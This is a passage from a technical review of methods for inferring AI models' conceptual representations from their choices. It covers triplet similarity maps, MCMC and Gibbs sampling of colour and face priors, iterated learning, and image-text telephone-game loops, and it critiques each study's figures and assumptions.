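| Estimated ceiling for those predictions | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Correlation of predicted with measured similarity (48 objects) | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
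| Objects placed in the right category | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that were easy to label | 60 of 66 | 57 of 66 | 62 of 66 |

Guessing would predict a third of the choices and put about a tenth of the objects in the right one of 18 categories. The ceiling accounts for inconsistency, since no map can predict a choice that changes when the question is repeated. Du and colleagues estimated the models' ceilings by repeating 1,000 triplets at least 14 times each. These ceilings are surprisingly low for a temperature of 0.01, at which repeated answers should rarely differ.

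Many of the dimensions had clear themes, such as animals, food, vehicles and electronics. In Gemini's map, 42 of the 66 correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension, compared with 31 in ChatGPT-3.5's. People had separate dimensions for red, white and black, but neither model did, even though Gemini saw the photos. The models made finer distinctions between kinds of objects than people did. For example, ChatGPT-3.5 separated wild animals from livestock, and frozen treats from hot drinks. In some triplets, people grouped two objects because both were red, while ChatGPT-3.5 grouped two because both were protective.

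Finally, Du and colleagues compared the maps with brain scans of four people looking at photos of everyday scenes. The models had never judged these photos, so the researchers trained a regression to predict an object's 66 coordinates from CLIP's internal embeddings, and used it to place the photos on each map. When they compared patterns of similarity across the brain, Gemini's map did about 85% as well as the human map and ChatGPT-3.5's about 60%. When they used the coordinates to predict activity at each point in the brain, Gemini's map did nearly as well as the human map and ChatGPT-3.5's did 90% as well.

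CLIP contributed much of this result, since every coordinate for the new photos came from its embeddings. It can't explain all of it, because Gemini's map was a better match than CLIP alone for brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. But the comparison is between a map built from Gemini's answers and human brain activity, and it doesn't use Gemini's activations. It supports the claim that the map captures something about how people see objects, but provides little evidence about how Gemini encodes them.

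### Does the map describe the model or the method?

Some features of the maps come from the fitting. Du and colleagues chose 66 dimensions for both models to match the human map, after starting with 100 and finding that predictions stopped improving at about 60. The penalty also determines some features that the data don't. Adding a dimension on which every object has the value √10 would raise all dot products by 10, turning 3, 1 and 0 into 13, 11 and 10, but every probability would stay the same. SPoSE leaves this dimension out because it would increase the penalty without improving predictions. A model could well encode "this is a physical object" in this way, and triplets of physical objects would never reveal it.

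Other features look more reliable. When Du and colleagues repeated the fit from 20 different random starts, 37 of ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions reappeared with an average correlation above 0.9, and 31 of Gemini's with one above 0.8, though Gemini's least stable dimension reached only 0.22. Fitting SPoSE to random representations gave dimensions that nobody could interpret, so the method doesn't produce meaningful themes from random data. A stricter test is to fit the same choices with a different method. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) does this with the 4.7 million human judgments, first converting them into similarities between pairs and then choosing the number of dimensions by how well they predict held-out data. The same could be done with a closed model's choices, and any dimension that appeared under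 only one method would be suspect.

Open models allow a direct check of the fitting step. Du and colleagues computed choices from a model's activations, always pairing the two objects with the most similar vectors, and fitted SPoSE to those choices. The fitted maps predicted new choices about 90% as accurately as the activations did, so SPoSE can evidently recover a geometry when the choices come from it.

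The weakest part of this method is the connection between a model's activations and its answers. When Du and colleagues asked two open models to pick the odd one out, the similarities from their answers correlated with those from their activations at 0.55 for Llama 3.1, a language model, and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model. A correlation of 0.38 means that one set accounts for about 14% of the variation in the other. These figures seem more like a warning against using behaviour to probe closed models, at least for vision-language models, though Du and colleagues take them as a sign that it can be used this way.

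The low figure may understate how well the model's activations match its answers, for two reasons. The Qwen2-VL activations came from the end of its image encoder, before the language model processed them, and a later layer might have matched the answers better. The comparison also used raw distances between activations, without reweighting any directions. In 2023, *Human alignment of neural network representations* found that open vision models agreed with human triplet choices much better after a linear transformation trained on such choices. Activations can therefore contain the relevant information even when the raw distances between them reflect it poorly.

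Qwen2-VL's answers also resembled human judgments (0.70) far more than its image activations did (0.42). Perhaps the language model picks out the properties that people care about. Or it may have learned from human writing how people tend to answer questions about similarity, in which case the map partly describes what it learned about those answers.

### What a human-like map says about a model

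Many of these studies judge a map by how well it agrees with people's judgments. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) looked for what produces that agreement. They gave 77 open models the names of 128 THINGS objects in a slightly different triplet task, asking which of two objects was more similar to a third. Fitting n objects in d dimensions takes on the order of n·d·log₂n judgments. For 128 objects in 30 dimensions, that is 128 × 30 × 7 = 26,880, and they collected 35,000 from each model. They scored each map by how much of the variation in the human map it explained after Procrustes alignment.

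Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of agreement with people. Larger models also agreed more, but size made no significant difference after the analysis accounted for other differences between the models. Training on images didn't help, and in the full analysis it was associated with lower agreement. That result is weak evidence about VLMs, because few of the models were trained on images and all of them judged only words.

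Instruction tuning could improve a model's concepts or only its ability to answer similarity questions. *Cat, Rat, Meow* tested 32 open language models on word triplets and found that even small models' internal representations can reach human-level agreement with people's judgments. So a poor map may come from a model's trouble answering the question rather than from its concepts, and a researcher who sees only the answers can't tell which is the cause.

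Studdiford and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, which agreed with people less than several open models did, even though those models score much lower on standard benchmarks. FastText, an older and far smaller system that gives each word one fixed vector, also did notably well. If word vectors can produce a human-like map of common objects, finding such a map in a closed model reveals very little about how that model works.

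### Could the model be judging names?

FastText's success raises a problem for maps made from pictures, because a VLM might recognise a hammer, a saw and a frog and then compare only the words. In that case, its map would look the same even if its image encoder supplied nothing but labels. ChatGPT-3.5 saw no pictures, yet its map sorted objects into categories better than Gemini's. Gemini's instructions may have encouraged naming, since they told it to focus on the object and, if it didn't recognise one, to base its judgment on its best guess of what the object could be.

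Gemini's map had dimensions for roundness, graininess and crowding, which ChatGPT-3.5's mostly lacked. This is some evidence that Gemini used the images, but the two were different models from different companies, so the images may not explain the whole difference. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues compared human and model representations of about 4,442 words. Models trained on language alone fell short on features tied to the senses and to movement, so those features are the best place to look for a contribution from vision.

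Rocks are a better test than household objects of whether a model's similarity judgments depend on the pictures or only on their names. The name "obsidian" implies dark and shiny, but it doesn't distinguish the twelve photos of that rock type. *Human and machine perception of material similarities* went further and gave GPT-4o triplets drawn from 32 pictures of a single shape that differed only in material, so GPT-4o couldn't use the object's name to choose between them. It could still have put the material into words, such as "polished metal". Ruling this out completely would require pictures whose differences are too fine for any short description. A simpler check is to have the VLM name every picture, run the same triplets on those names, and see which parts of the map built from pictures are missing from the map built from names.

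### Do different tasks give the same map?

If a map describes a model's concepts, asking about those concepts in a different way should produce roughly the same map. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023). They made one map from lists of each item's features, a second from triplets and a third from ratings of every pair. For people, the feature map explained 96% of the variation in the triplet map and 84% in the rating map, and the triplet and rating maps shared 72% of their variation. The feature lists came from Dutch-speaking Belgians and the other judgments from Americans, up to two decades later.

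GPT-3 did the same tasks in text. For the feature task, it first listed each item's features, then answered yes or no for every combination of item and feature, including whether an alligator has wheels. Its feature and triplet maps shared 72% of their variation, as much as the least similar pair of human maps, but its rating map explained less than half of the variation in either. GPT-3's feature map explained 89% of the variation in the human feature map, while its rating map explained only 51% of the variation in the human rating map. Suresh and colleagues conclude that a language model may lack a stable conceptual core and may organise its representations differently for each task.

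The figures support only the narrower conclusion that GPT-3 was bad at rating pairs. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the human ratings were averaged over ten people, which reduces noise. When Suresh and colleagues had some models reason step by step before answering, the resulting maps were closer to people's. However, only some of these models became more consistent across tasks, and none came near the human level of consistency.

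The later rock study partly addresses this. GPT-4o's ratings under two differently worded prompts correlated at 0.92 and produced almost identical maps, which predicted how people sorted rocks. So a newer model can give usable ratings. But the agreement between prompts shows only that the ratings are stable across wordings of one task, and because people did the sorting, the study doesn't show that GPT-4o would sort the rocks according to its own map.

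*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) had language models infer a concept from examples in the prompt. It found that their internal representations converged on a shared structure that didn't depend on the context and that predicted human judgments. This is evidence that models have something like a core conceptual structure, but a model could have one and still answer a rating question without using it.

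People's judgments also shift with context, so a model shouldn't be expected to agree perfectly across tasks. The human figures of 72% to 96% are a fairer standard, but the larger studies of later models don't show whether those models meet it, because Du and colleagues and Studdiford and colleagues used only triplets, and Sanders and colleagues used only ratings. None of them tested GPT-6 or Gemini 4. Repeating the three tasks on a current VLM, with photos in place of words, would take about 21,000 short queries if the model listed as many features as GPT-3 did.

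## Can a model's choices reveal what it expects things to look like?

A similarity map might place strawberries close to cherries without showing what colour a model associates with strawberries. A probability distribution p(x|c) can describe this association, where c is a concept, such as "strawberry", and x is a possible appearance, such as a colour. A model that associates strawberries with red would have a high p(x|c) for crimson, a lower one for orange and one near zero for blue. Asking the model for a strawberry's colour yields only one colour, and asking it to describe the whole distribution relies on its ability to report on itself. But a long sequence of simple choices can produce samples from the distribution, provided the model makes those choices in the right way.

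### Choosing between two colours

Statisticians use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) to sample from distributions that they can't compute directly. A Markov chain is a sequence of random states in which each state depends only on the one before it. Sanborn and Griffiths, in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* (2007), had people carry out one step of the algorithm. With a model in the person's place, it works like this:

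1. Start with any colour x, such as orange.
2. Propose a new colour x′ by changing x at random, with changes in either direction equally likely.
3. Ask the model which of the two colours better matches "strawberry".
4. Record the colour it picks, make that the current colour, and go back to step 2.

The recorded colours will eventually follow p(x|c) if the model accepts each proposal with the probability given by the Barker rule:

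A = p(x′|c) / (p(x′|c) + p(x|c)).

If crimson is three times as probable as orange, the model should accept a move from orange to crimson 3/(3 + 1) = 75% of the time, and a move from crimson to orange 25% of the time. Suppose these are the only two colours and the chain is at crimson in 75% of steps. It then leaves crimson in 0.75 × 0.25 = 18.75% of all steps and returns to it in 0.25 × 0.75 = 18.75%, so the proportions stay the same. The same balance holds between every pair when there are more colours. The first steps still depend on the starting colour, so researchers discard them.

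Why would anyone choose by this rule? Sanborn and Griffiths imagined telling a person that one of two objects belongs to category c and the other comes from somewhere else. If neither object is more likely than the other to have come from elsewhere, Bayes' rule gives exactly A as the probability that x′ is the member of c. The person must then pick x′ with that probability, a habit that psychologists call probability matching. Someone more decisive would pick the likelier object more often. Sanborn and Griffiths describe this with an exponent γ:

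A = p(x′|c)^γ / (p(x′|c)^γ + p(x|c)^γ).

With γ = 2, odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1, and the acceptance rate rises from 75% to 90%. The chain then samples a distribution proportional to p(x|c)^γ, which peaks in the same places as p(x|c) but is narrower. To test the method, Sanborn and Griffiths trained people to recognise farmed fish whose heights followed a bell curve. Chains from 40 people recovered the average height well, but their spread tended to be too wide.

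The exponent matters even more for a closed model. When a model answers with a single token, halving the temperature squares the odds, just as raising γ from 1 to 2 does. Collecting more choices won't separate γ from p(x|c), because a broad distribution with decisive choices predicts the same answers as a narrow one with less decisive choices. So an outsider who doesn't know how the service samples its answers can find the most typical colour, but not how much variation the model expects around it.

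### Filling in one number at a time

Gibbs sampling is a form of MCMC that updates one dimension at a time. It suits colours because three numbers can specify any colour: hue (an angle from 0 to 360), saturation and lightness (both from 0 to 100). Suppose the chain starts at [270, 50, 50], a purple. The researcher hides the hue and asks the model to complete the colour of a strawberry. The model answers 355, which is red. The researcher next hides the saturation in [355, ?, 50], and the model answers 85. The researcher then hides the lightness, and after that the hue again. If every answer is a random draw from the distribution of the missing number given the other two, the completed colours are samples from p(x|c).

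*Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues, 2020) gave people a slider for one dimension at a time. A slider position carries more information than a choice between two options, and researchers don't have to decide how far a proposal should jump. For eight words, including "strawberry" and "cloud", independent raters judged that colours from the slider matched the words better than colours from two-way choices. Averaging ten people's slider positions at each step improved the ratings again. But averaging also removes the randomness that sampling depends on, and as the noise in the answers approaches zero, the procedure becomes a search for the single best colour.

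### GPT-4's colours

In 2024, Zhu and colleagues tried both methods on GPT-4 with the colours of chocolate, lemon, strawberry, grass, eggshell and lavender. They also tried two simpler methods for comparison. In direct prompting, they asked GPT-4 for a colour code 500 times. In direct sampling, they drew random codes, asked GPT-4 whether each one matched the object, and kept those that got a yes. For MCMC, 90% of the proposals were small changes to the current colour and 10% were new random colours. Every method except direct prompting ran as four separate chains of 500 steps.

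To check that the chains had settled, Zhu and colleagues used R̂, a statistic that compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. It is close to 1 when chains with different starting points have reached the same distribution, and researchers usually accept values up to 1.1. Gibbs sampling typically settled within 10 steps, and MCMC took longer. They then divided the colour space into 1,800 boxes and measured the Hellinger distance between GPT-4's distribution and the human distribution Harrison and colleagues had collected. This distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

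| Object | Direct prompting | Direct sampling | MCMC | Gibbs sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Lemon | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Strawberry | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Grass | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Eggshell | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Lavender | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

Taken at face value, the table shows that GPT-4's colour distributions barely overlapped with people's, since 19 of the 24 distances are 0.93 or more. MCMC produced the distributions closest to people's for four of the six objects, which Zhu and colleagues count in favour of adaptive methods, but its average distance of 0.91 is only slightly better than the other methods' 0.95 to 0.96.

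Some of that distance probably comes from how it was measured. Harrison and colleagues ran five chains of 30 steps for each word, which gives at most 150 human colours across 1,800 boxes. Even two sets of samples from the same broad distribution could share few boxes. The human data also came from a version of the experiment that averaged several people's answers at each step, so the human distributions were narrower than any one person's. Measuring the distance between two halves of the human data would show how low the distance could realistically go.

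A bigger limitation is that GPT-4 was given only colour codes, not the colours themselves, so the experiment measured how it connects words with numbers. A model could learn those connections from web pages that list colour codes, without processing any pictures. The Gibbs prompt also asked for the value that would match the object "as well as possible", which encourages the model to give its best answer rather than a random draw. That may be why those chains settled so quickly, since chains soon agree if the model gives nearly the same number every time.

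### From colour codes to pictures

Cherep, Maes and Singh extended the method to images in *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (August 2026). They tested three closed VLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4) and one open one, Qwen3-VL 235B. All the pictures came from FLUX.1-schnell, an open image generator to which they had added sliders. For each of four subject areas, they trained 64 sliders, each shifting the picture in a different direction in CLIP's embedding space, and kept ten with recognisable effects. One face slider adds eyeglasses, for example, and another adds a smile. The ten slider values, each between 0 and 1, replace hue, saturation and lightness.

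VLMs were bad at setting a slider themselves because they moved it back and forth in tiny steps, so Cherep and colleagues combined the two methods. At each step, a computer draws a random new value for one slider and generates two pictures, one with the old value and one with the new. The VLM sees them in random order and answers a question such as "Which face better matches this adjective: trustworthy?" Its choice serves as the Barker step, and the procedure moves on to the next slider. The random order is useful because a model that always picked the first picture would be choosing between the old and new values at random, and its chains would show no preference.

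The researchers used 23 target words, including "criminal" for faces, "expensive" for paintings, "manipulated" for photos and "sittable" for objects. For every combination of model and word, they ran ten chains of 2,000 choices, for a total of 1.84 million choices. They also ran a check with a known answer, in which Qwen3-VL judged plain tiles of colour. For all eight of Harrison and colleagues' words, the chains centred on the expected colour. So the method can work when the model sees the colours, at least for this open model.

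In the main experiment, a median slider value of 0.5 means no preference. All four models strongly associated "intelligent" with eyeglasses (0.74 to 0.85) and "fun" with smiling (0.82 to 0.87). They also put the slider labelled "East Asian" below 0.5 for "attractive", "trustworthy", "intelligent" and "hardworking". For "attractive", the medians ranged from 0.16 for Gemini to 0.35 for Claude. But eyeglasses made a face less trustworthy for Claude (0.28) and more trustworthy for Gemini (0.65). The rank correlations between pairs of models were 0.42 to 0.69 for whether a photo looked authentic or manipulated, but only 0.07 to 0.30 for paintings.

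The directions all four models agree on are more trustworthy than the exact values, because many of the chains had not settled. For faces, R̂ was above 1.1 for 49% of GPT-5.4's slider results, 62% of Claude's and 90% of Gemini's, and it was above 1.5 for almost a third of Gemini's. Each chain's 2,000 choices were split among ten sliders, so each slider got only 200 proposals. Gemini accepted about 15% of the proposals for faces, so a typical slider moved about 30 times in a chain. The most extreme figures in the study, including the 0.16, come from Gemini.

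The slider labels are another source of doubt. Cherep and colleagues generated them automatically by comparing pictures with a list of descriptions. For the "East Asian" slider, the next-best descriptions were "bloodshot eyes" and "freckled skin". If the slider does redden the eyes, a model could rank those faces as less attractive for reasons unrelated to ethnicity. The finding justifies a controlled test for bias, but it doesn't establish that the model is biased.

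The chains can also reach only faces that the sliders can produce. In a separate test with ten descriptions of people, Qwen3-VL's chains reached matching faces for eight, but the match rate was 20% for "hispanic person" and zero for "elderly person". The absence of elderly faces from the "trustworthy" results is therefore uninformative.

"What the model picks as the best illustration of a word" is a safer description of the samples than "what it expects to see". The prompts ask which picture matches a word better, and an exaggerated example may match better than a typical one. A value of 0.85 for eyeglasses under "intelligent" doesn't imply that Claude expects 85% of intelligent people to wear them. Harrison and colleagues had already noted that this kind of sampler visits options in proportion to how strongly the chooser prefers them, and that these preferences need not correspond to probabilities.

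Cherep and colleagues also had the models rate single pictures from 1 to 10 while one slider varied. These ratings produced flatter distributions than the chains did, and the two methods disagreed more for words where the sliders influenced one another more (a correlation of 0.63). This makes sense because varying one slider at a time can't detect a preference for a combination, such as glasses with a beard. The pattern is some evidence that chains find associations that ratings miss. But as Cherep and colleagues acknowledge, a more concentrated distribution can still be wrong, and chains that get stuck also produce concentrated distributions.

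### Chains of inferences

The methods above start from a named concept and test what the model expects it to look like. Iterated learning instead starts from data and aims to estimate the model's prior, which is the probability it assigns to each hypothesis before it receives any evidence. The model infers a hypothesis from the data, a computer generates new data from that hypothesis, and the model makes a new inference from the new data. Chains that alternate between images and captions have a similar structure.

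Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved that such a chain converges to the prior if the learner samples each hypothesis h from its posterior distribution, p(h|d) ∝ p(d|h)p(h), where d is the data. Suppose the hypotheses at some step already follow the prior. The data generated from them then have the distribution p(d) = Σ p(d|h)p(h), summing over all hypotheses. Sampling from the posterior for those data gives

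Σ p(h|d)p(d) = Σ p(d|h)p(h) = p(h), summing over all possible data.

So once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there. It gets there from any starting point as long as every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other and the chain doesn't cycle. This holds however much data the learner sees at each step. The procedure is a form of Gibbs sampling that alternates between hypotheses and data.

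For example, suppose a model sees blurred photos of a chess piece that is either a pawn or a bishop, and its prior probability for a pawn is 0.8. Blurred pawns look round-topped 90% of the time, and blurred bishops look pointed 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a pawn is 0.97 for a round-topped photo and 0.31 for a pointed one. If the model samples its answers with these probabilities, "bishop" follows "pawn" with probability 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.69, or about 0.09, and "pawn" follows "bishop" with probability 0.1 × 0.97 + 0.9 × 0.31, or about 0.37. In the long run, the share of "pawn" answers is 0.37/(0.37 + 0.09), or 0.80, which is the prior. The influence of the first photo roughly halves at every step, so ten steps are enough.

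Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied this method to GPT-4 with text questions. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each topic, at a temperature of 1. In one task, GPT-4 read a man's current age and predicted his lifespan. The computer then drew a new current age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan. The chains settled after about two steps for lifespans and 11 for films' box-office takings. For six everyday quantities, the peaks of GPT-4's distributions matched those from human chains, though Zhu and Griffiths compared them by eye because the human results were published only as graphs.

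They also tested whether a recovered prior could predict GPT-4's answers to new questions about how strongly a protein affects a gene. Although this prior is supposed to be GPT-4's own, it gave only a small improvement over a flat prior. When the protein could switch the gene on, predictions based on the recovered prior correlated with GPT-4's answers at 0.86, compared with 0.85 for the flat prior. When the protein could switch the gene off, the correlations were 0.79 for the recovered prior and 0.72 for the flat one, but the flat prior had a slightly smaller average error.

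The researcher decides how the data arise from each hypothesis, but Yan, Chater and Sanborn (2026) point out in *PriorProbe* that the participant may have a different view, which would bias the result. If the model in the chess example believed that blurring misleads 30% of the time instead of 10%, its chain would settle at 84% pawns rather than 80%. Their solution, which they tested on people, has the participant alternate between picking the face that better shows a given emotion and picking the emotion that better fits the chosen face. The chain can then recover both the prior and the participant's own view of how faces relate to emotions.

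### If the model always picks the most probable answer

The convergence proof requires the model to sample from its posterior, so it doesn't apply if the model always picks the most probable hypothesis. In the chess example, such a model would answer "pawn" to every photo of a round-topped piece and "bishop" to every photo of a pointed one. Each answer would then change with probability 0.1, and the chain would settle at 50% pawns even though the prior is 80%. With a prior of 95%, even a photo of a pointed piece is more likely to show a pawn, so the chain would settle at 100% pawns. Griffiths and Kalish showed that for such learners the outcome depends on both the prior and the amount of information in the data.

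Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, argue that this could explain one of GPT-4's stranger results. In Zhu and Griffiths' coin task, GPT-4 read the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in the next 100. A computer then simulated ten more flips using the predicted proportion, and these steps were repeated to form a chain. Most chains ended near 0% or 100% heads, as if GPT-4 believed that most coins always land on the same side.

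Cui and Yu offer a simpler explanation. Suppose the model copies the observed proportion, so it predicts 70 heads out of 100 after seeing seven out of ten. The next ten simulated flips might contain eight heads or five, so the proportion drifts at random. Once a set of ten flips has no heads or all heads, the model predicts 0 or 100, and the chain stays there. The extremes come from the procedure, and a model with no prior expectations about coins would produce them too.

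Their test varies the starting value. A chain that samples from the posterior reaches the same distribution from any reasonable start. If a model instead copies proportions, the chance of ending at 100% heads equals the starting proportion of heads, so chains that start with three heads out of ten end there 30% of the time. GPT-4o-mini behaved this way, even at a temperature of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku gave the same distribution from every start, centred near 50%, as expected if a model's prior favours fair coins. GPT-4o always ended near 100% heads because it avoided predicting zero. In the lifespan task, every model they tested reached similar distributions from all starting values. They didn't test the original GPT-4, so its coin result is doubtful but not refuted, and its lifespan result looks sounder.

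A model can pass this test without sampling from its posterior. The chess model that always picks the likelier piece settles at 50% pawns from any starting photo. Changing the amount of evidence would distinguish it from a posterior sampler. If the blurring were misleading 30% of the time, and the model accounted for this, a posterior sampler would still settle at 80% pawns, while the model that always picks the likelier piece would settle at 100% instead of 50%. The equivalent change in the coin task would be to show 50 flips at each step instead of ten.

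Deterministic choices also undermine MCMC. A model that always picks the better match will never accept a worse colour, so its chain climbs to a peak and stays there. If there is only one peak, every chain ends in the same place, and a researcher can't tell from the final colours that the spread is missing. A direct check is to show the model each pair of colours many times. If crimson beats orange in 75% of the repeats and orange beats brown in 75%, the Barker rule implies that crimson should beat brown in 90%, because the odds multiply (3 × 3 = 9 to 1). A match would show that the choices have the right form, although γ would remain unknown.

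If a service reports log-probabilities, as OpenAI's still does for some models, researchers don't need chains. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, treat the log-odds of each answer as the sum of a fixed prior, the evidence in the prompt, and noise. In one test, they gave open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families random strings of letters and asked how many places in the alphabet a cipher had shifted them. Random letters favour no particular shift, so any consistent preference has to come from the model. Each model had clear and distinct preferences. Cheng and colleagues don't assume that the models reason by Bayes' rule, and they present the fitted prior as a summary of behaviour rather than something stored inside the model.

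## What do image-text loops and image edits show about linked concepts?

Two concepts can be linked without being similar. A dog looks nothing like its lead, but many photos show both, and a model trained on those photos may draw a lead when the prompt mentions only a dog. Similarity maps aren't designed to measure such links, and researchers have looked for them in two other ways. One is the image-text loop, in which a model describes a picture, a generator turns the description into a new picture, and the cycle repeats. If two concepts both keep appearing over many cycles, the models may have a strong association between them. The other is to ask an image editor to change one object and look for changes elsewhere in the picture.

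### The telephone game

Zhao and colleagues call their loop a telephone game, after the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it passes from player to player. For a cow and a can of Coke, it works like this:

1. A language model writes a short prompt that puts both on a plain white background. If the two differ a lot in size, it places them next to each other.
2. An image generator draws the prompt.
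3. A VLM describes the picture in one detailed paragraph, covering objects, colours, materials, lighting and style.
4. A language model reads the description and records whether it mentions each concept. A bull counts as a cow.
5. The description becomes the new prompt, and the next round begins at step 2.

Each game has five rounds, and Zhao and colleagues played three games for each pair. The pair's score is its co-occurrence frequency:

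F(A, B) = (rounds in which both A and B appear) / (r × n),

where r is the number of games and n is the number of rounds in each. If the cow and the can both appear in five rounds of the first game, three of the second and two of the third, the score is (5 + 3 + 2)/15 = 10/15, or 0.67.

The idea is that models distort unfamiliar combinations into familiar ones. In one game the VLM described a cow as a pig, and in another the generator drew a balloon where the prompt asked for a cherry. A single step may change very little, perhaps producing an animal that is part cow and part pig, but repeating the cycle makes the change large enough to see.

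### What survived

Zhao and colleagues built a dataset called Telescope from 150 common concepts, which form 11,175 pairs. They ranked the pairs by similarity and selected 400 at even intervals. In the main experiment, GPT-4o described the pictures and DALL-E 3 drew them, a combination now long out of date. In 246 of the 400 pairs, at least one concept went missing in at least one round.

Similarity explained almost none of the variation in score among those 246 pairs. The score had a correlation of 0.05 with semantic similarity, measured with CLIP embeddings, and −0.18 with visual similarity, measured with ResNet-50 embeddings. With this many pairs, the second correlation is unlikely to be chance, so pairs that look alike probably do break down slightly more often, perhaps because the models confuse them. But visual similarity accounts for only 3% of the variation.

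The scores agreed much better across companies. Zhao and colleagues played the same games with models from StepFun and with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and Wanx2.1. The correlations were 0.51 between OpenAI and StepFun, 0.48 between OpenAI and Qwen, and 0.50 between StepFun and Qwen. The researchers connect this agreement with the hypothesis that large models converge on similar representations.

The two sets of correlations aren't quite comparable. When correlating scores with similarity, Zhao and colleagues left out the 154 pairs with perfect scores, because a longer game might have lowered those scores too. Narrowing the range of scores tends to lower a correlation. The comparison between companies used all 400 pairs. The scores are also noisy, because once a description omits the can, the next prompt doesn't mention it either, so three games of five rounds provide much less information than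 15 independent tests. Replaying every game on the same system would show how closely its scores match between runs, and therefore how high their correlation with anything else could be.

Telescope also has 450 complex scenes, which show each of the 150 concepts in three ways: on a TV screen, in the style of Van Gogh, and made of wood. The breakdown rates were 74.0% for the TV, 76.7% for Van Gogh and 56.0% for wood. Zhao and colleagues then looked for a third concept that might hold a scene together. Adding "cartoon style" to the TV scenes cut the number of concepts that broke down from 111 to 64, a rate of 42.7%.

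This evidently worked as a way to write prompts, but it is less certain that "cartoon style" forms a bridge between concepts inside the models. People watch cartoons on televisions, so the phrase may simply make the describer more likely to mention the screen. Zhao and colleagues also tried their candidate bridges on the same 150 concepts they used to report the gain, which favours candidates that did well by chance, although chance alone would hardly produce a drop of 31 percentage points. Testing the phrase on new concepts, alongside an unrelated phrase such as "in black and white", would settle both doubts.

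### Does survival measure a connection?

Zhao and colleagues interpret the score as the strength of the connection between two concepts in the system's "hidden space". The biggest problem for this interpretation is their own baseline. When they played the game with only one concept, which had no other concept to be weakly connected to, it still disappeared or turned into something else 26.4% of the time. With two copies of the same concept, the rate was 24.4%.

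As a rough calculation, suppose every concept has a 26.4% chance of breaking down in any game, whatever it appears with. Both members of a pair then survive one game with probability 0.736² = 0.54, and all three games with probability 0.54³ = 0.16, so 84% of pairs would break down at least once. If instead the same 26.4% of concepts fail in every game and the rest never do, 46% of pairs would break down. The actual figure was 62%, between the two, so the total number of breakdowns is about what one would expect if the models had no connections between concepts.

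Particular pairs could still be linked. To find them, researchers would have to run each concept through the loop alone and compare the pair's score with the product of the two separate scores. If the cow alone scores 0.9 and the can alone scores 0.8, the pair should score about 0.72 without a link, so a score of 0.9 would be evidence of one. Concepts that are hard to generate might also explain some of the agreement between companies. If every generator has trouble with cherries, all pairs that include a cherry will get low scores with every generator.

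Another difficulty is that GPT-4o and DALL-E 3 were separate models that exchanged only text and pictures, so there was no single hidden space in which a cow and a can could be connected. A low score could come from the describer, the generator, or the way one responds to the other's wording. Researchers can separate these by testing each model alone. They could show the describer real photos that contain both objects and count how often it omits one, then give the generator a fixed prompt many times and count how often it fails to draw one. Even excellent models will lose some detail because, as *The Describe-Then-Generate Bottleneck* (2025) points out, words can't carry all of a picture's colour gradients, textures and spatial relations. This limit affects the can's shade more than whether the can appears at all.

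Using a single integrated model removes only part of the problem. Zhao and colleagues tried a few examples by hand on GPT-4o's built-in image generator, released in March 2025. A dog on a TV screen became a dog in a picture frame and stayed that way, which they take as a sign that "dog" is more strongly connected to "frame" than to "TV". But one model's images and descriptions can still differ greatly. *Modal Aphasia* reports that leading models can reproduce famous film artwork almost perfectly but get crucial details wrong when asked to describe it from memory. So a concept might vanish from the description even though the model represents it well and could draw it.

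In *The Telephone Game*, Mollah, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran similar loops on seven open systems. Five used a single network for both describing and drawing, one shared part of its network between the two tasks, and one combined two independent models, LLaVA and Stable Diffusion XL. BAGEL, a single-network model, preserved the original meaning over many rounds. VILA-U and Janus, which also use a single network, lost it quickly despite competitive scores on single steps. A shared network evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can draw what it recognises. Even BAGEL, when shown a chessboard, correctly answered that White was winning, but drew a generic board when prompted for one on which White wins.

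The scoring method adds its own errors. Zhao and colleagues' judge read only the description, so it would count the can as lost if the VLM left out a can that was in the picture, and as present if the VLM described one that wasn't. Mollah and colleagues avoided this in one of their tests by running an object detector on each picture to check for the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. *UniCorn* (2026) uses another check, in which a model draws a prompt and then answers separate questions about its own picture. Asking directly about the can would catch one that a general description left out. The detector is safer for studying links, since a model that associates cows with cans might report a can that isn't there.

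Finally, Zhao and colleagues asked two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, why some pairs survived. For the cow and the Coke can, the suggested explanation was that shops sell Coke near milk and that milk cartons often show cows. This may be true, but it's very weak evidence. In the prompt, the researchers had already told the reasoning model that the pair was stable and that the systems favour closely related concepts, then asked for the reasons. A good language model could probably have explained the opposite result just as well. A fairer test would ask it to predict which pairs survive before it sees the results. A simpler explanation is that, in the example Zhao and colleagues supplied, the can towered over the cow and had a bright logo, so any describer would have had trouble leaving it out.

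### Where loops end up

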